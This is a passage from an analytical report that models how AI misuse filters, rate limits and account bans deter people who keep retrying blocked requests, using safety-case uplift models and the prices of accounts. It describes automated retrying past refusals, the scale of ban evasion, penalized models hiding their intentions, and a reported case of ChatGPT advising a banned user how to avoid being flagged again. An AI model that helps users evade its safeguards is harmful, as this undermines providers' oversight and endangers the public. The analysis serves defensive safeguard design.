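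These studies contradict the second premise for people with a weak or passing interest. Even an extra page can stop about a quarter of them. The premise fits the evidence much better for people who have already made an effort or feel anonymous.

### Fear of a sanction nobody can see

A user may also worry that a block has hidden consequences. A fallback on Fable 5, for example, doesn't show whether anyone will review the attempt. The worry is reasonable, since Anthropic mentions "retroactively analyzing patterns of misuse" among its safeguards. Like other ambiguous risks, it could deter people who would otherwise assume that nobody was watching.

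The fear should fade in anyone who tests it. Suppose a person thinks there is a 20% chance that a blocked request will lead to a ban, and holds that belief about as firmly as if they had seen five blocked requests and one ban. The updating rule from the previous section then gives these estimates:

| Further blocks with no ban | Estimated chance of a ban per block |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 5 | 10% |
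| 15 | 5% |
| 45 | 2% |
| 95 | 1% |

Testing the threat of punishment takes no extra work, because each failed attempt to get past the filter is also evidence that blocks go unpunished. At a pass rate of 5%, the average person will get past the filter at about the time their fear of punishment has fallen to 4%. People can learn even faster from others who report being blocked many times without consequences.

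An empty threat to ban users deters people longest if they never test it. Someone who needs their account for work may decide that a 20% risk of losing it is too high, and so never learn that the true risk is zero. The people who do test the threat mostly have little to lose, so it tends to deter cautious people but not reckless ones. A provider could mislead people who test it by recording flags silently and banning them later, but then the threat would be real.

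### Needing more than one pass

The third premise holds for a single dangerous fact but not for a long project, such as the ten-question task, which takes about 200 submissions at a pass rate of 5%. Even a submission that gets through may return only a harmless answer that fell within the filter's safety margin, or an answer made worse by disguising the request.

None of this gives the person anything to fear. It does multiply the delay, so the fourth step's claim that there is "no reason to stop" is less convincing for people with limited time or patience. Someone using a script may barely notice the difference between 20 submissions and 200.

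### Blocked, recorded, punished

Providers publish block rates, and it is easy to read a 99% block rate as a 99% chance of being caught. But a person who sends a harmful request faces three different probabilities:

- the chance that the filter blocks the request
- the chance that the provider records a flag against the account
- the chance that a sanction follows

Suppose two providers flag only blocked requests and sanction only flagged accounts.

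| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 99% | 60% |
| Blocked requests that lead to a flag | 10% | 100% |
| Flags that lead to a sanction | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of a sanction per harmful request | About 1% | 30% |

Although Provider A prevents far more misuse on the first try, people have much more reason to fear trying with Provider B. If Provider A stopped issuing sanctions, it would still block 99% of attempts, but nobody would be punished for trying.

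The criminological evidence on certainty mostly concerns arrest, which identifies a person and usually hurts them even without a conviction. The nearest equivalent for a misuse filter is somewhere between a flag and a sanction. A hidden flag is weaker than an arrest because it has no effect on the person until the provider acts on it, and it may identify only an account that the person can abandon.

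A block has no close equivalent in that evidence. Nagin's sentinels, such as a guard outside a bank, also prevent crimes, but robbers avoid the guard because they expect to be arrested if they try. A filter on its own carries no such threat, so it is more like a locked door. Research showing that certainty deters more than severity therefore doesn't support the claim that a higher block rate deters more. A higher block rate can still discourage people who conclude that they will never succeed.

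### Four kinds of user

A block deters most users who are merely curious about what the model will say and have no plan for the answer, because a small interruption can outweigh a weak wish. It may have the opposite effect on some. Howell and colleagues cite a suggestion that signs warning of petty crimes such as pickpocketing encourage those crimes by advertising them, and a block could likewise make an answer seem more interesting. Deterring curious users probably prevents little harm, since few would have acted on what they learned, but it leaves the provider fewer harmless attempts to sort through when looking for serious ones.

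A novice with a serious aim, such as someone who wants to make a weapon but lacks the training, has a much stronger reason to retry. The second premise mostly holds for this person, unless they fear hidden monitoring. But their pass rate is likely to be low, because rewording a technical request well takes some knowledge of the subject. They may need many answers, and they may be unable to tell a correct answer from a damaged one. The filter may therefore stop them from succeeding even if it doesn't deter them from trying.

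Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest that people searching on Ahmia have moved towards the anonymity of the dark web but may not yet know how to find their way around it. Blocks and warnings led some of them to seek help, but the overall rate of forbidden searches stayed about the same. This result may not apply to people planning violence, who may be less open to offers of help than people distressed by their own behavior.

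A professional criminal group closely resembles the person the argument describes. It can automate its attempts, divide them among members and accept the delay as part of the work. The honeypot experiments suggest how such a group might respond to a threat it took seriously. The intruders returned about as often but stayed for less time, and Howell and colleagues note that hackers often hide their identity and erase traces of their visits. A filter with credible sanctions might therefore make a group more careful before it made the group stop, but without sanctions the group has no reason even to be careful.

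Fear does not deter an automated agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own), which can keep sending requests until it succeeds or reaches a limit. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a research prototype that used language models to carry out the steps of an attack and automatically asked again when a model refused. On two kinds of task, the larger model sometimes refused 10% to 20% of requests, but it eventually complied with every request it had refused. These refusals came from the model itself, not a separate filter, but the program would retry just as persistently against a filter.

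If a person runs the agent, a sanction can still deter that person. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) treats penalties for automated accounts as acting on the people who create them. The operator may tell the agent to stop after a few blocks to protect the account. If a block carries no sanction, the operator has no such reason to stop the agent, and retrying takes the operator almost no effort.

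Deterrence is harder to apply to an agent that misbehaves without instructions, so a filter has to work by preventing the misbehavior. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which examines incidents of AI misbehavior, finds no sign in the record that any system expected a sanction, and some systems persisted for 10 to 34 hours. A developer could penalize misbehavior during training, but the paper warns that this may teach evasion. It cites an experiment in which penalized models hid their intentions and continued to misbehave.

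### Switching to a model without a provider's filter

Someone blocked by a filter can also switch to a different model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so people can download the models and run them on their own computers. The developer then can't impose a filter, record requests or ban anyone. The model's training may still make it refuse, but the person can retry without anyone seeing the attempts. Refusals may also be rare. In *Ransomware 3.0*, the smaller of the two models never refused.

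Being able to switch to a downloaded model limits how much trouble a filter can cause a determined person. Someone who could get an equally good answer from the downloaded model will stop retrying once retrying becomes more trouble than switching. Having alternatives also limits how much a ban can hurt, because a banned person loses only what the filtered model offers beyond them.

The value of a filter therefore depends on how much better the filtered model is than the alternatives. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the results of the Amazon bypass. Blocking those requests does little to stop an attacker who is willing to switch models. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model but has fewer safeguards, is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. For tasks that need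 this extra ability, switching means accepting a worse result or failing. The gap can close when somebody releases a stronger open model, even if the filter works as well as before.

Evidence from other settings suggests that people switch to another service when it is easy. Nurmi, Paju and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users*, found illegal images easily available through 21 of the 26 most-used Tor search engines, so someone Ahmia blocks has many alternatives. On Pornhub, by contrast, people who received a warning typically stayed on the site and watched legal videos. That may reflect casual users more than determined ones, and Scanlan and colleagues could not rule out that some also looked elsewhere.

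Switching takes more effort with AI models than with search engines, because running a capable model requires suitable hardware and some technical skill. A curious user probably won't bother. A novice may find it difficult, or may settle for a small model that gives unreliable answers. A professional group can buy or rent the equipment, and an agent's operator can connect the agent to another model. The users who are hardest to deter are therefore often those who can switch most easily.

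Sanctions will drive some people who resubmit blocked requests to unfiltered models sooner. This helps protect the provider's own model from misuse, which is a gain if that model is much stronger than the alternatives. If it is not, sanctions may do little to reduce harm, and the provider loses the chance to notice what those people are trying to do.

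## The expected cost of retrying, and what rate limits add

Even when no sanction follows, each retry takes effort to write, the provider may charge for it, and it may count toward a daily limit on the account. At a pass rate of p, one success takes 1/p tries on average, so the effort, charges and used quota can add up even if they are small for each try.

Let m be the price of one try, h the hours of a person's time it takes, and w the value of an hour to that person. The expected cost of one success is

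C = (m + w × h) / p

If the person can make k tries a day, a success takes 1/(p × k) days on average. A task that needs ten blocked answers takes ten times as many tries and days.

The cost depends heavily on whether a person or a script sends the requests. Suppose each try costs one cent, and a person whose time is worth $20 an hour takes a minute to write one by hand.

| Pass rate | Average number of tries | Cost by hand | Cost by script |
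|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | $6.87 | $0.20 |
| 1% | 100 | $34 | $1 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 3,000 | $1,030 | $30 |

Another try is worth making if its chance of success times the value of the answer exceeds the cost of the try. If someone values the answer at $500 and the chance of success is 1 in 3,000, a try is worth about 17 cents. That is half the cost of writing it by hand and 17 times the cost of sending it by script, so only the scripted try is worth making. Someone who had good reason to start has no reason to stop, even after 1,000 failures, unless those failures suggest that this request is one of the hard ones.

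Providers can raise m by charging for blocked requests. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic did not charge API customers for requests blocked before any output, or count those requests toward their rate limits. It now counts every blocked request toward those limits. It also introduced a charge for some kinds of block "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale", but only in the categories where its filters produce the fewest false positives.

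At normal prices the charge is small ($30 in the table). A fee above 17 cents per block would make even scripted retries not worthwhile for the person who values the answer at $500. At 17 cents, an honest customer who sent 100,000 requests and had 0.05% of them wrongly blocked would pay only about $8.50. But someone who valued the answer at $1 million would keep retrying unless the fee exceeded $333 per block, a fee few honest users would accept.

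### Capping all requests or only flagged ones

A daily cap on tries slows down even people who don't care about money, but current rate limits are far too high to do this. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists a limit of 4,000 requests a minute to the Fable models for organizations on the Start tier, the lowest of its standard tiers, and 13,000 for those on the Scale tier. At 4,000 a minute, 3,000 tries take 45 seconds. A separate limit of 500,000 input tokens a minute would stretch that to three minutes if each request were 500 tokens long. The Start tier also caps spending at $500 a month, but that would pay for 50,000 tries at a cent each, and blocked requests that are free don't count toward it.

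Anthropic could not lower these limits much without hurting legitimate customers. An agent working on a large program may send thousands of requests, and a company sorting documents can submit up to 100,000 in one batch. Anthropic would have to cut the Start tier's limit by a factor of 57,600 to hold everyone to 100 requests a day.

The alternative is to cap only requests that the provider has flagged as looking like misuse. GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes a similar approach, in which a provider may warn, temporarily restrict or ban a user whose requests it repeatedly blocks. A cap of 100 flagged requests a day would hardly ever affect an individual doing ordinary work, but it would cut a script from millions of tries a day to 100.

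To enforce such a cap, the provider must refuse every request from an account that has used up its 100 flags, or send those requests to a weaker model, until the next day. Restricting only flagged requests isn't enough, because the provider can't tell in advance whether the next request will be harmful and get past the filter.

That is a problem for large customers, because filters also flag harmless requests. The filter that Cunningham and colleagues measured refused 0.05% of ordinary queries. A customer sending 200,000 harmless requests a day would therefore reach the cap, and one sending the full 4,000 a minute would get 2,880 false flags a day. Fable 5's safeguards trigger in just under 5% of sessions, so a company with 2,000 sessions a day could expect about 100 to trigger them even without any misuse. A company that offers a public chatbot may also send all its users' requests through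 one account, so a single persistent user could use up the allowance for everyone.

The provider could instead cap flags as a share of an account's traffic, but then a person can earn more tries by sending harmless requests. With a cap of 0.2%, making 100 flagged tries a day takes 50,000 requests, or $500 a day at a cent each. People can then spend money instead of waiting, and a well-funded group can pay that much. The provider could also set a higher threshold for flags than for blocks. Honest users would then collect fewer flags, but any try that scored between the two thresholds would be blocked without counting towards the cap.

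A cap on flagged requests does not restrict someone who already knows a wording that a deterministic filter allows, because requests with that wording are not flagged. The cap only slows the search for such a wording.

### What login systems do about guessing

Designers of login systems have dealt with repeated attempts for decades. A random guess at a six-digit code has a one in a million chance of being right, but that offers little protection if a script can guess without limit. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's rules for government login systems, therefore allow at most 100 consecutive failures on an account. After that, the system must disable the password or device, and the owner has to register it again. A hundred guesses at a six-digit code have about a one in 10,000 chance of success. NIST chose the limit to balance that risk against the trouble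 of restoring access to people who had made mistakes.

OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, part of a security standard for websites, sets a looser limit of 100 failed attempts an hour on one account. This only slows an attack, whereas NIST's limit ends it. At 100 an hour, an attacker gets 876,000 guesses a year. If the code keeps changing, so that each guess has a fresh one in a million chance of being right, the attacker has a 58% chance of succeeding within that year. A daily cap on flagged requests likewise delays a patient person without ever stopping them.

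A provider could follow NIST and allow each account 100 flagged requests in total. If the filter passed 1 in 3,000 attempts, an account would have a 3.3% chance of getting a given request through before it reached the limit. If the filter passed 5%, the chance would be 99.4%. A limit on attempts therefore works only with a filter that is already strong, but a filter behind a strict limit doesn't need to withstand endless attempts. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* applies the same reasoning to lists of forbidden passwords, which need to include only the guesses an attacker is likely to make before reaching the limit.

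NIST also suggests making people wait after each failure, with the wait rising from 30 seconds to an hour as they approach the limit. This might suit misuse filters better than a fixed daily cap. Someone with two false positives in a morning would hardly notice the delay. At the one-hour wait, though, a person could make only 24 tries a day and would need 125 days to make 3,000.

The comparison with login limits also fails on when to reset the count. NIST recommends that systems disregard earlier failures after a successful login, because a correct password is good evidence that the person owns the account. But an allowed request is no evidence that the sender is honest, since anyone can send a harmless one. If a provider reset its count after every allowed request, senders would rarely reach the limit, so it has to count flags over a period instead.

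The most important difference from password guessing is that a person trying to get past a misuse filter uses up attempts on their own account, so each extra account gives them a new allowance. Someone guessing one victim's password uses up attempts on the victim's account and gains nothing by opening accounts of their own.

### Measuring the effort that safeguards demand

The formula gives the cost of retrying but not how many people that cost would stop. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) offers a method for estimating that number. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, a hypothetical developer tries to show that an AI assistant adds no more than a chosen amount to the expected harm from misuse. It covers novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less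 than $30,000, and counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

The developer in the example trains the model to refuse, runs classifiers on requests and answers, and checks customers' identities. It suspends and then bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the police. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks and retrains its models every 24 hours on any that it finds.

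Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Testers then try to get the model to answer them. They can reword requests, split them up or take them in any order, and they can buy techniques from other people if a novice could. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model). Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests the model had fulfilled after a given time. The developer combines these curves and extends them to estimate how long larger numbers of requests would take.

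The testers must be at least as capable as the novices and must want to succeed. The developer therefore pays them for results, drops contractors who do much worse than the others, and avoids testers who own shares in the company, since they would benefit if the safeguards looked strong.

Bans would disrupt this test because testers would spend much of their time replacing accounts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) contributed to the work, and its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that testing all safeguards at once is often impractical. The main evaluation therefore never bans anyone. Instead, testers learn when they would have been banned and have a penalty added to their recorded time.

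A separate "ban evaluation" determines the size of the penalty. Different testers try to get past the identity checks and obtain a new account, and the developer measures how long that takes. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers cannot try, such as using a stolen identity. If a replacement account takes 10 hours, the developer records 50 hours for a tester who worked for 20 hours and would have been banned three times. The developer needs to repeat the ban evaluation only when the identity checks change.

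Retraining needs a similar adjustment. A novice who finds a universal jailbreak might use it for only a few questions before the next day's retraining removes it, but a tester could use it on the whole set within an hour. During the test, the developer therefore retrains after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. The limit is three because experts judged that a novice could not benefit from more answers than that in a day.

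### The uplift model

The next step is to compare the time safeguards add with how long people are willing to persist. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation an uplift model, because it estimates how much the assistant increases risk compared with a world without it. It uses these quantities:

- a is the expected number of attempts a year, and D is the expected damage from each successful one.
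- f(t) is the probability density of the time t that a novice will spend on an attempt before giving up.
- P_none(t), P_pre(t) and P_post(t) are the chances of success after time t with no assistant, with an unguarded assistant and with a guarded one.
- Q is the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day with the unguarded assistant.
- E(r) is the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests, which the tests estimate. It varies from person to person.

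The yearly risk without the assistant is the number of attempts, times the damage from each success, times the average chance of success over everyone who tries:

R_none = a × D × ∫ P_none(t) f(t) dt

The risk with the guarded assistant has the same form:

R_post = a × D × ∫ P_post(t) f(t) dt

The uplift is the difference between them:

U = R_post − R_none

The printed formula for R_none contains P_pre where the definitions call for P_none, which appears to be a mistake. As printed, the formula would compare the guarded assistant with the unguarded one, so the uplift could never be above zero, however weak the safeguards were.

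The last equation connects the model to the tests:

P_post(r/Q + E(r)) = P_pre(r/Q)

The novice takes r/Q days to make r requests with the unguarded assistant. Making the same requests with the guarded one gives the novice the same chance of success but takes E(r) days longer. Safeguards reduce risk in this model because some people give up during the extra time.

### A worked case

Suppose a task takes 60 days with an unguarded assistant, and anyone who persists that long succeeds. Suppose also that the length of time people are willing to persist follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days. The share willing to persist for at least t days is then e^(−t/60), so about 37% of people last the 60 days and succeed.

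If a filter blocks one essential answer but lets through 1 in 3,000 tries on average, and each account is capped at 100 flagged requests a day, getting the answer takes an average of 30 days. The task then takes 90 days, and 22% of people finish it. With ten accounts in parallel, a person can make 1,000 tries a day, so the filter adds only three days and 35% finish.

To calculate the uplift, suppose also that the task would take 180 days without any AI.

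| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist | Increase over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 180 | 5% | |
| Unguarded assistant | 60 | 37% | 32 points |
| Filter and cap, one account | 90 | 22% | 17 points |
| Filter and cap, ten accounts | 63 | 35% | 30 points |

The filter and cap remove almost half of the uplift for people with one account, but only about 6% for people with ten. In general, if the pass rate is p and each of n accounts has a daily cap of k, the delay is 1/(p × k × n) days. Halving the pass rate therefore has the same effect on the delay as halving the cap, and doubling the number of accounts cancels either change. The share who finish the task changes with the cap as follows.

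| Flagged requests allowed per account per day | One account | Ten accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 37% |
| 100 | 22% | 35% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 22% |

A strict cap can be very effective against one account. With a cap of ten attempts a day, the same filter adds 300 days. Using ten accounts cuts the delay to 30 days, unless the provider can link them and apply one cap to all of them. The price of extra accounts then matters more than the exact size of the cap.

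These figures assume everyone waits exactly the average time, but some people get the answer on the first day and others wait for months. Accounting for this variation raises the share who finish with one account from 22% to about 25%, because short waits raise the chance of finishing more than long waits lower it. If the task instead needed ten answers, each with a pass rate of 1 in 300, the average delay would still be 30 days, but it would vary much less between people, and about 23% would finish.

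### When the safeguards suddenly fail

The risk can change after release, because many more people can look for ways past the safeguards and share what they find. The safety case therefore requires the developer to keep testing and to correct a dangerous deployment within a month by improving the safeguards or restricting access.

Clymer and colleagues used a simulation to check whether a one-month deadline is short enough. They started attempts at random times, then released a universal jailbreak that made the safeguards useless. In their illustration, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level because novices who were partway through still had work to do, so the deadline was short enough. It would not be if the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open problem. Their argument is also hard to make for harms that need only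 a few requests, because getting one or two past the filter may be enough.

### The weakest assumptions

Clymer and colleagues say theirs is a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and list six assumptions, "some of which are false". They argue that a developer can choose inputs that err towards overstating the risk, though that will be harder for some assumptions than for others.

- The model assumes that time is the only thing through which the assistant affects risk. A ban enters as ten hours of lost work, for example, and the fear of a police report does not enter at all. This may overstate the risk from people who are easily frightened. But a better assistant might also let novices do things that no amount of time would have let them do alone.
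- It assumes that a fixed number of attempts occur each year, however strong the safeguards are. A filter with a strong reputation might discourage people from starting, while news of a jailbreak might encourage them.
- It assumes that attempts are independent. In reality, one person's discovery can help everybody else. Continued testing partly deals with this, since testers may look for shared techniques, but only if they find them as quickly as novices do.
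- It assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. Someone whose request keeps failing may find another route, or get that answer from a different model.

The distribution of persistence, f(t), may be the weakest input, because it comes from expert judgement and there is little data to check it against. The worked case uses an exponential curve, so an extra 30 days always removes 39% of the people who remain, however long they have already spent on the task. Suppose instead that half of all novices give up after ten days and the other half after 110. The mean is still 60 days, but the half who would finish a 60-day task would also finish if the filter stretched it to 90 days, so the filter would stop nobody.

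E(r) can also overstate the delay when retries are automated, because it adds the time spent on evasion to the time spent on the task. That is reasonable for a person who has to stop work to write each request, but a script can keep trying while its owner works on other steps. If the blocked answer isn't needed until the fortieth day, a 30-day wait may add nothing to the total. Even when the owner has to wait, 30 days of waiting for a script is less tiring than 30 days of work, so fewer people would give up than the 22% figure implies.

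A developer can reduce this error by letting testers use scripts and several accounts at once, because testers with only one account will overstate the delay somebody with ten would face. The ban evaluation has a similar weakness. A person who prepares spare accounts in advance can switch immediately after a ban, so the ten hours per account may not interrupt the attack at all.

### Whether many retries make a jailbreak less severe

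The same question about automation affects how companies rate jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. It adds scores for how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can discover it. A technique that needs "a great deal of skilled prompting and many retries" gets a low mark on the third score, called ease of weaponization.

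Skilled prompting takes human effort, but retries can be automated. At a minute each, 3,000 retries take 50 hours by hand, which is a good reason to consider a technique less dangerous. With a script, they take almost none of the user's time. The draft defines ease of weaponization by human effort, so on a strict reading a scripted technique that needs 3,000 retries should score about as high as one that works immediately. Someone who follows the draft's example instead of its definition would give it a low score. The draft would be clearer if it required an estimate of the human time, money and waiting needed for each success.

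How long retrying takes depends on the provider as well as the technique. A script can make 3,000 tries in minutes if the provider doesn't cap flagged requests, but needs a month on one account if the cap is 100 a day. The same technique could therefore be much more severe on one company's service than on another's. Retries also produce blocks that a provider can notice. If somebody acts on those blocks, that is a reason to rate the technique as less severe, even when a script does the retrying.

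Anthropic also lowers the score for capability gain if a technique produces many outputs and only an expert can tell which of them work. A novice who can't judge the answers gains less from repeated attempts. The need for expertise is less of an obstacle in cybersecurity, where a program can sometimes test whether code works.

The draft allows for rare successes. The total is a minimum, and raters can raise the level if a single output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, is dangerous enough, even if the technique that found it is unreliable.

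## Account bans and the price of a new account

A daily cap only delays a script, but after a ban the person running it needs a new account to continue. The price of that account then becomes part of the cost of retrying.

### A race between a pass and a ban

Suppose a provider records a flag for every blocked request and bans the account at the k-th flag. The person succeeds if one request passes before then, and fails only if the filter blocks all of the first k tries. The chance of success on one account is therefore

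1 − (1 − p)^k

This is the formula for repeated attempts, except that the provider now chooses the number of attempts. With a pass rate, p, of 5% and three strikes, the chance is 14%, so one success takes about seven accounts on average. With a pass rate of 1%, the chance is 3%, and one success takes about 34 accounts. If each account costs A, the average cost of a success is

A / (1 − (1 − p)^k)

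| Pass rate | Chance of success per account, three strikes | Average number of accounts | Cost at $1 an account | Cost at $100 an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 2 | $2 | $205 |
| 5% | 14% | 7 | $7 | $701 |
| 1% | 3% | 34 | $34 | $3,367 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 334 | $334 | $33,367 |

When k × p is small, the chance of success is close to k × p, and the cost of a success is close to A/(k × p). Doubling the price of an account therefore raises that cost about as much as halving the pass rate. A success can cost more with a mediocre filter and expensive accounts than with a good filter and cheap accounts. For example, it costs $205 at a 20% pass rate if accounts cost $100, but only $34 at a 1% pass rate if they cost $1.

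Allowing fewer strikes also raises the cost of getting a request past the filter. At a 5% pass rate, banning people at the first flag raises the average number of accounts needed from seven to 20, but it also bans honest users after a single false positive.

Someone who needs several answers can keep using an account after a success until its strikes run out. At a 5% pass rate, the ten-question task from earlier sections produces about 190 blocks, enough to get 63 accounts banned. Like a daily cap, a ban doesn't affect someone who already knows a wording that a deterministic filter allows, but it makes finding one more expensive. A search that takes 500 submissions uses up about 167 accounts.

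The model also assumes that every block counts as a strike. Suppose the provider records only one block in ten. Tries that neither pass nor count have no effect on the race, so we can ignore them. Among the rest, the share that pass is

p / (p + 0.1 × (1 − p))

Careless record-keeping can remove most of the protection that a strict rule seems to offer. At p = 5%, it gives a person a 34% chance of a pass before the first strike and raises the chance of a pass before the third from 14% to 72%. The person then needs fewer than two accounts on average.

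### A cost formula from leaderboard cheating

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) makes a similar calculation for people who rig a ranking. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by showing visitors two anonymous answers and asking which is better. An attacker who can recognize one model's answers can vote for it every time it appears. If the attack takes N actions and the site allows at most m per account, it costs

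⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector

The brackets round N/m up to a whole number of accounts. The other terms are the price of an account, the cost of each action, and the one-time cost of building a program that recognizes the model, which the paper puts at $440. Without a limit on actions, one account is enough, and the $440 is nearly the whole cost.

In the paper's simulations, an attacker needed 3,127 votes to move the fifth-ranked model to first place. Casting them took about 206,000 interactions with the site, because the attacker had to wait for the right model to appear. With a limit of 1,000 interactions per account, the attacker would need about 206 accounts.

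For a misuse filter, N is the average number of tries, 1/p, and m is the number of strikes. Dividing N by m and rounding up gives the number of accounts needed. With three strikes, a 5% pass rate means 20 tries and seven accounts, and a 1% pass rate means 100 tries and 34 accounts, the same as in the race. At $1 each, the seven accounts cost $7. Writing 20 requests by hand costs about the same, by the previous section's estimate, but sending them by script costs 20 cents, so the accounts are almost the entire expense for anyone who automates.

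The paper recommends requiring a login tied to something like an email address or a phone number. Most honest people already have one, so they don't need to get anything new, while an attacker has to obtain another for each account. A fee per block is less precise, because honest users also pay it whenever the filter blocks them by mistake.

The paper also suggests using ordinary usage to set the limit on actions, for example at the median. A median limit would interrupt half of ordinary users, so a company that sells access would need to set the limit much higher or count only flagged requests. The paper concedes that almost nothing would stop a rich attacker, who could hire many real people to vote.

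### What a new account costs

Many websites text a code to check that a new account belongs to somebody with a phone. Sellers get around this by renting out numbers that can receive the code. A University of Cambridge index tracks the daily price of these verifications on more than 500 platforms. Over the year to July 2025, the average price varied widely between countries.

| Country of the phone number | Average price per verification |
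|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), which covers 197 countries, attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo identification rules. Prices also vary by platform. *What does a bot army cost?* (bluewin) gives averages of 8 cents for Facebook, 10 for X and Instagram, and 12 for Amazon. Verifications for WhatsApp and Telegram, where other people can see a user's phone number, cost more. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the 2025 paper's researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs are "absolutely trivial".

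An attacker can use a phone number from whichever accepted country has the cheapest ones. A provider that accepts cheap British numbers therefore gains little from the high price of Japanese ones, unless it treats some countries' numbers with more suspicion.

Accounts with an established reputation cost more. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack*, a security company's survey of account sellers, found Google Ads accounts priced from £5 to €300, which the sellers advertised as more trusted than ordinary accounts. Combining some of these prices with a three-strike rule gives the following costs per success.

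| Pass rate | US phone verification ($0.26) | Japanese phone verification ($4.93) | Account at the top advertising price (€300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.82 | $35 | €2,100 |
| 1% | $8.75 | $166 | €10,100 |
| 1 in 3,000 | $260 | $4,930 | €300,000 |

A person who values an answer at $500 would find it worth buying American phone verifications even against the strongest of these filters. At Japanese prices, buying them would still be worthwhile against the other two filters, but not against the strongest.

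These figures are only a rough guide to the price of an AI account, because phone verification is just one part of opening an account and a provider may also ask for a payment card. The market price also applies only to buyers who know where to shop. If a novice needs ten hours to replace an account, as in the earlier example of a ban evaluation, and values an hour at $20, the time alone is worth $200, more than 700 times the price of an American phone verification. A ban can therefore seriously hinder a novice even if it is a minor expense for a professional group.

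### Groups that replace accounts by the thousand

The best evidence on organized ban evasion comes from distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a competitor's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies bought access from resellers, who replaced each account that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

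The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Buying them at $1 each would add about 0.15 cents to the cost of an exchange, and at $100 each, about 15 cents. In the strike model, a person gets only a few tries per account. These accounts lasted much longer because most of their requests looked harmless on their own and could be recognized as misuse only from the overall pattern.

The campaigns then grew. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000,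 Alibaba was able to move its traffic quickly to the second because those accounts already existed.

Distillation differs from most of the misuse discussed here, but the September report also describes a case involving biology. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude, and it banned all the associated accounts. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities.

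The filter had a more lasting effect than the ban. The operator changed the platform to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models, and tested that none of the requests Claude would reject reached Claude. The filter therefore kept the most dangerous requests away from Anthropic's model, but other models could answer them. The research continued, and Claude still helped edit some of its written results.

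According to Anthropic, Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, gave up trying to copy Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities after the model's stronger safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's employees switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

### A second account after a ban

Individuals as well as organizations can evade bans. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and a person had then reviewed it (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI decided not to tell the police because it did not see credible and imminent planning.

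The attacker opened a second account. OpenAI already had a system for recognizing banned users who return, but the company found this account only after the attacker's name became public.

Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, describes what the journalist Mark Follman found in the chat history. Using the second account, the attacker told ChatGPT about the ban. ChatGPT reportedly explained why OpenAI had flagged the earlier conversations and suggested how to avoid another flag. It sometimes refused later requests, but the attacker got around the refusals by repeating the requests or changing them slightly.

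Follman could not find out whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account. If they did not, the main failure was in detecting the requests. If they did, but nobody linked the two accounts, a repeated offence would have looked like a first one. The two failures need different remedies, since a better classifier doesn't help link accounts.

More details may emerge in court. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports on several suits over the case. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that OpenAI is contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents.

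These cases are a biased sample, so they don't show that bans fail. A provider learns about a banned person's later behavior mainly when that person returns and somebody notices. The sample therefore leaves out people who give up after a ban and people who return undetected.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI do

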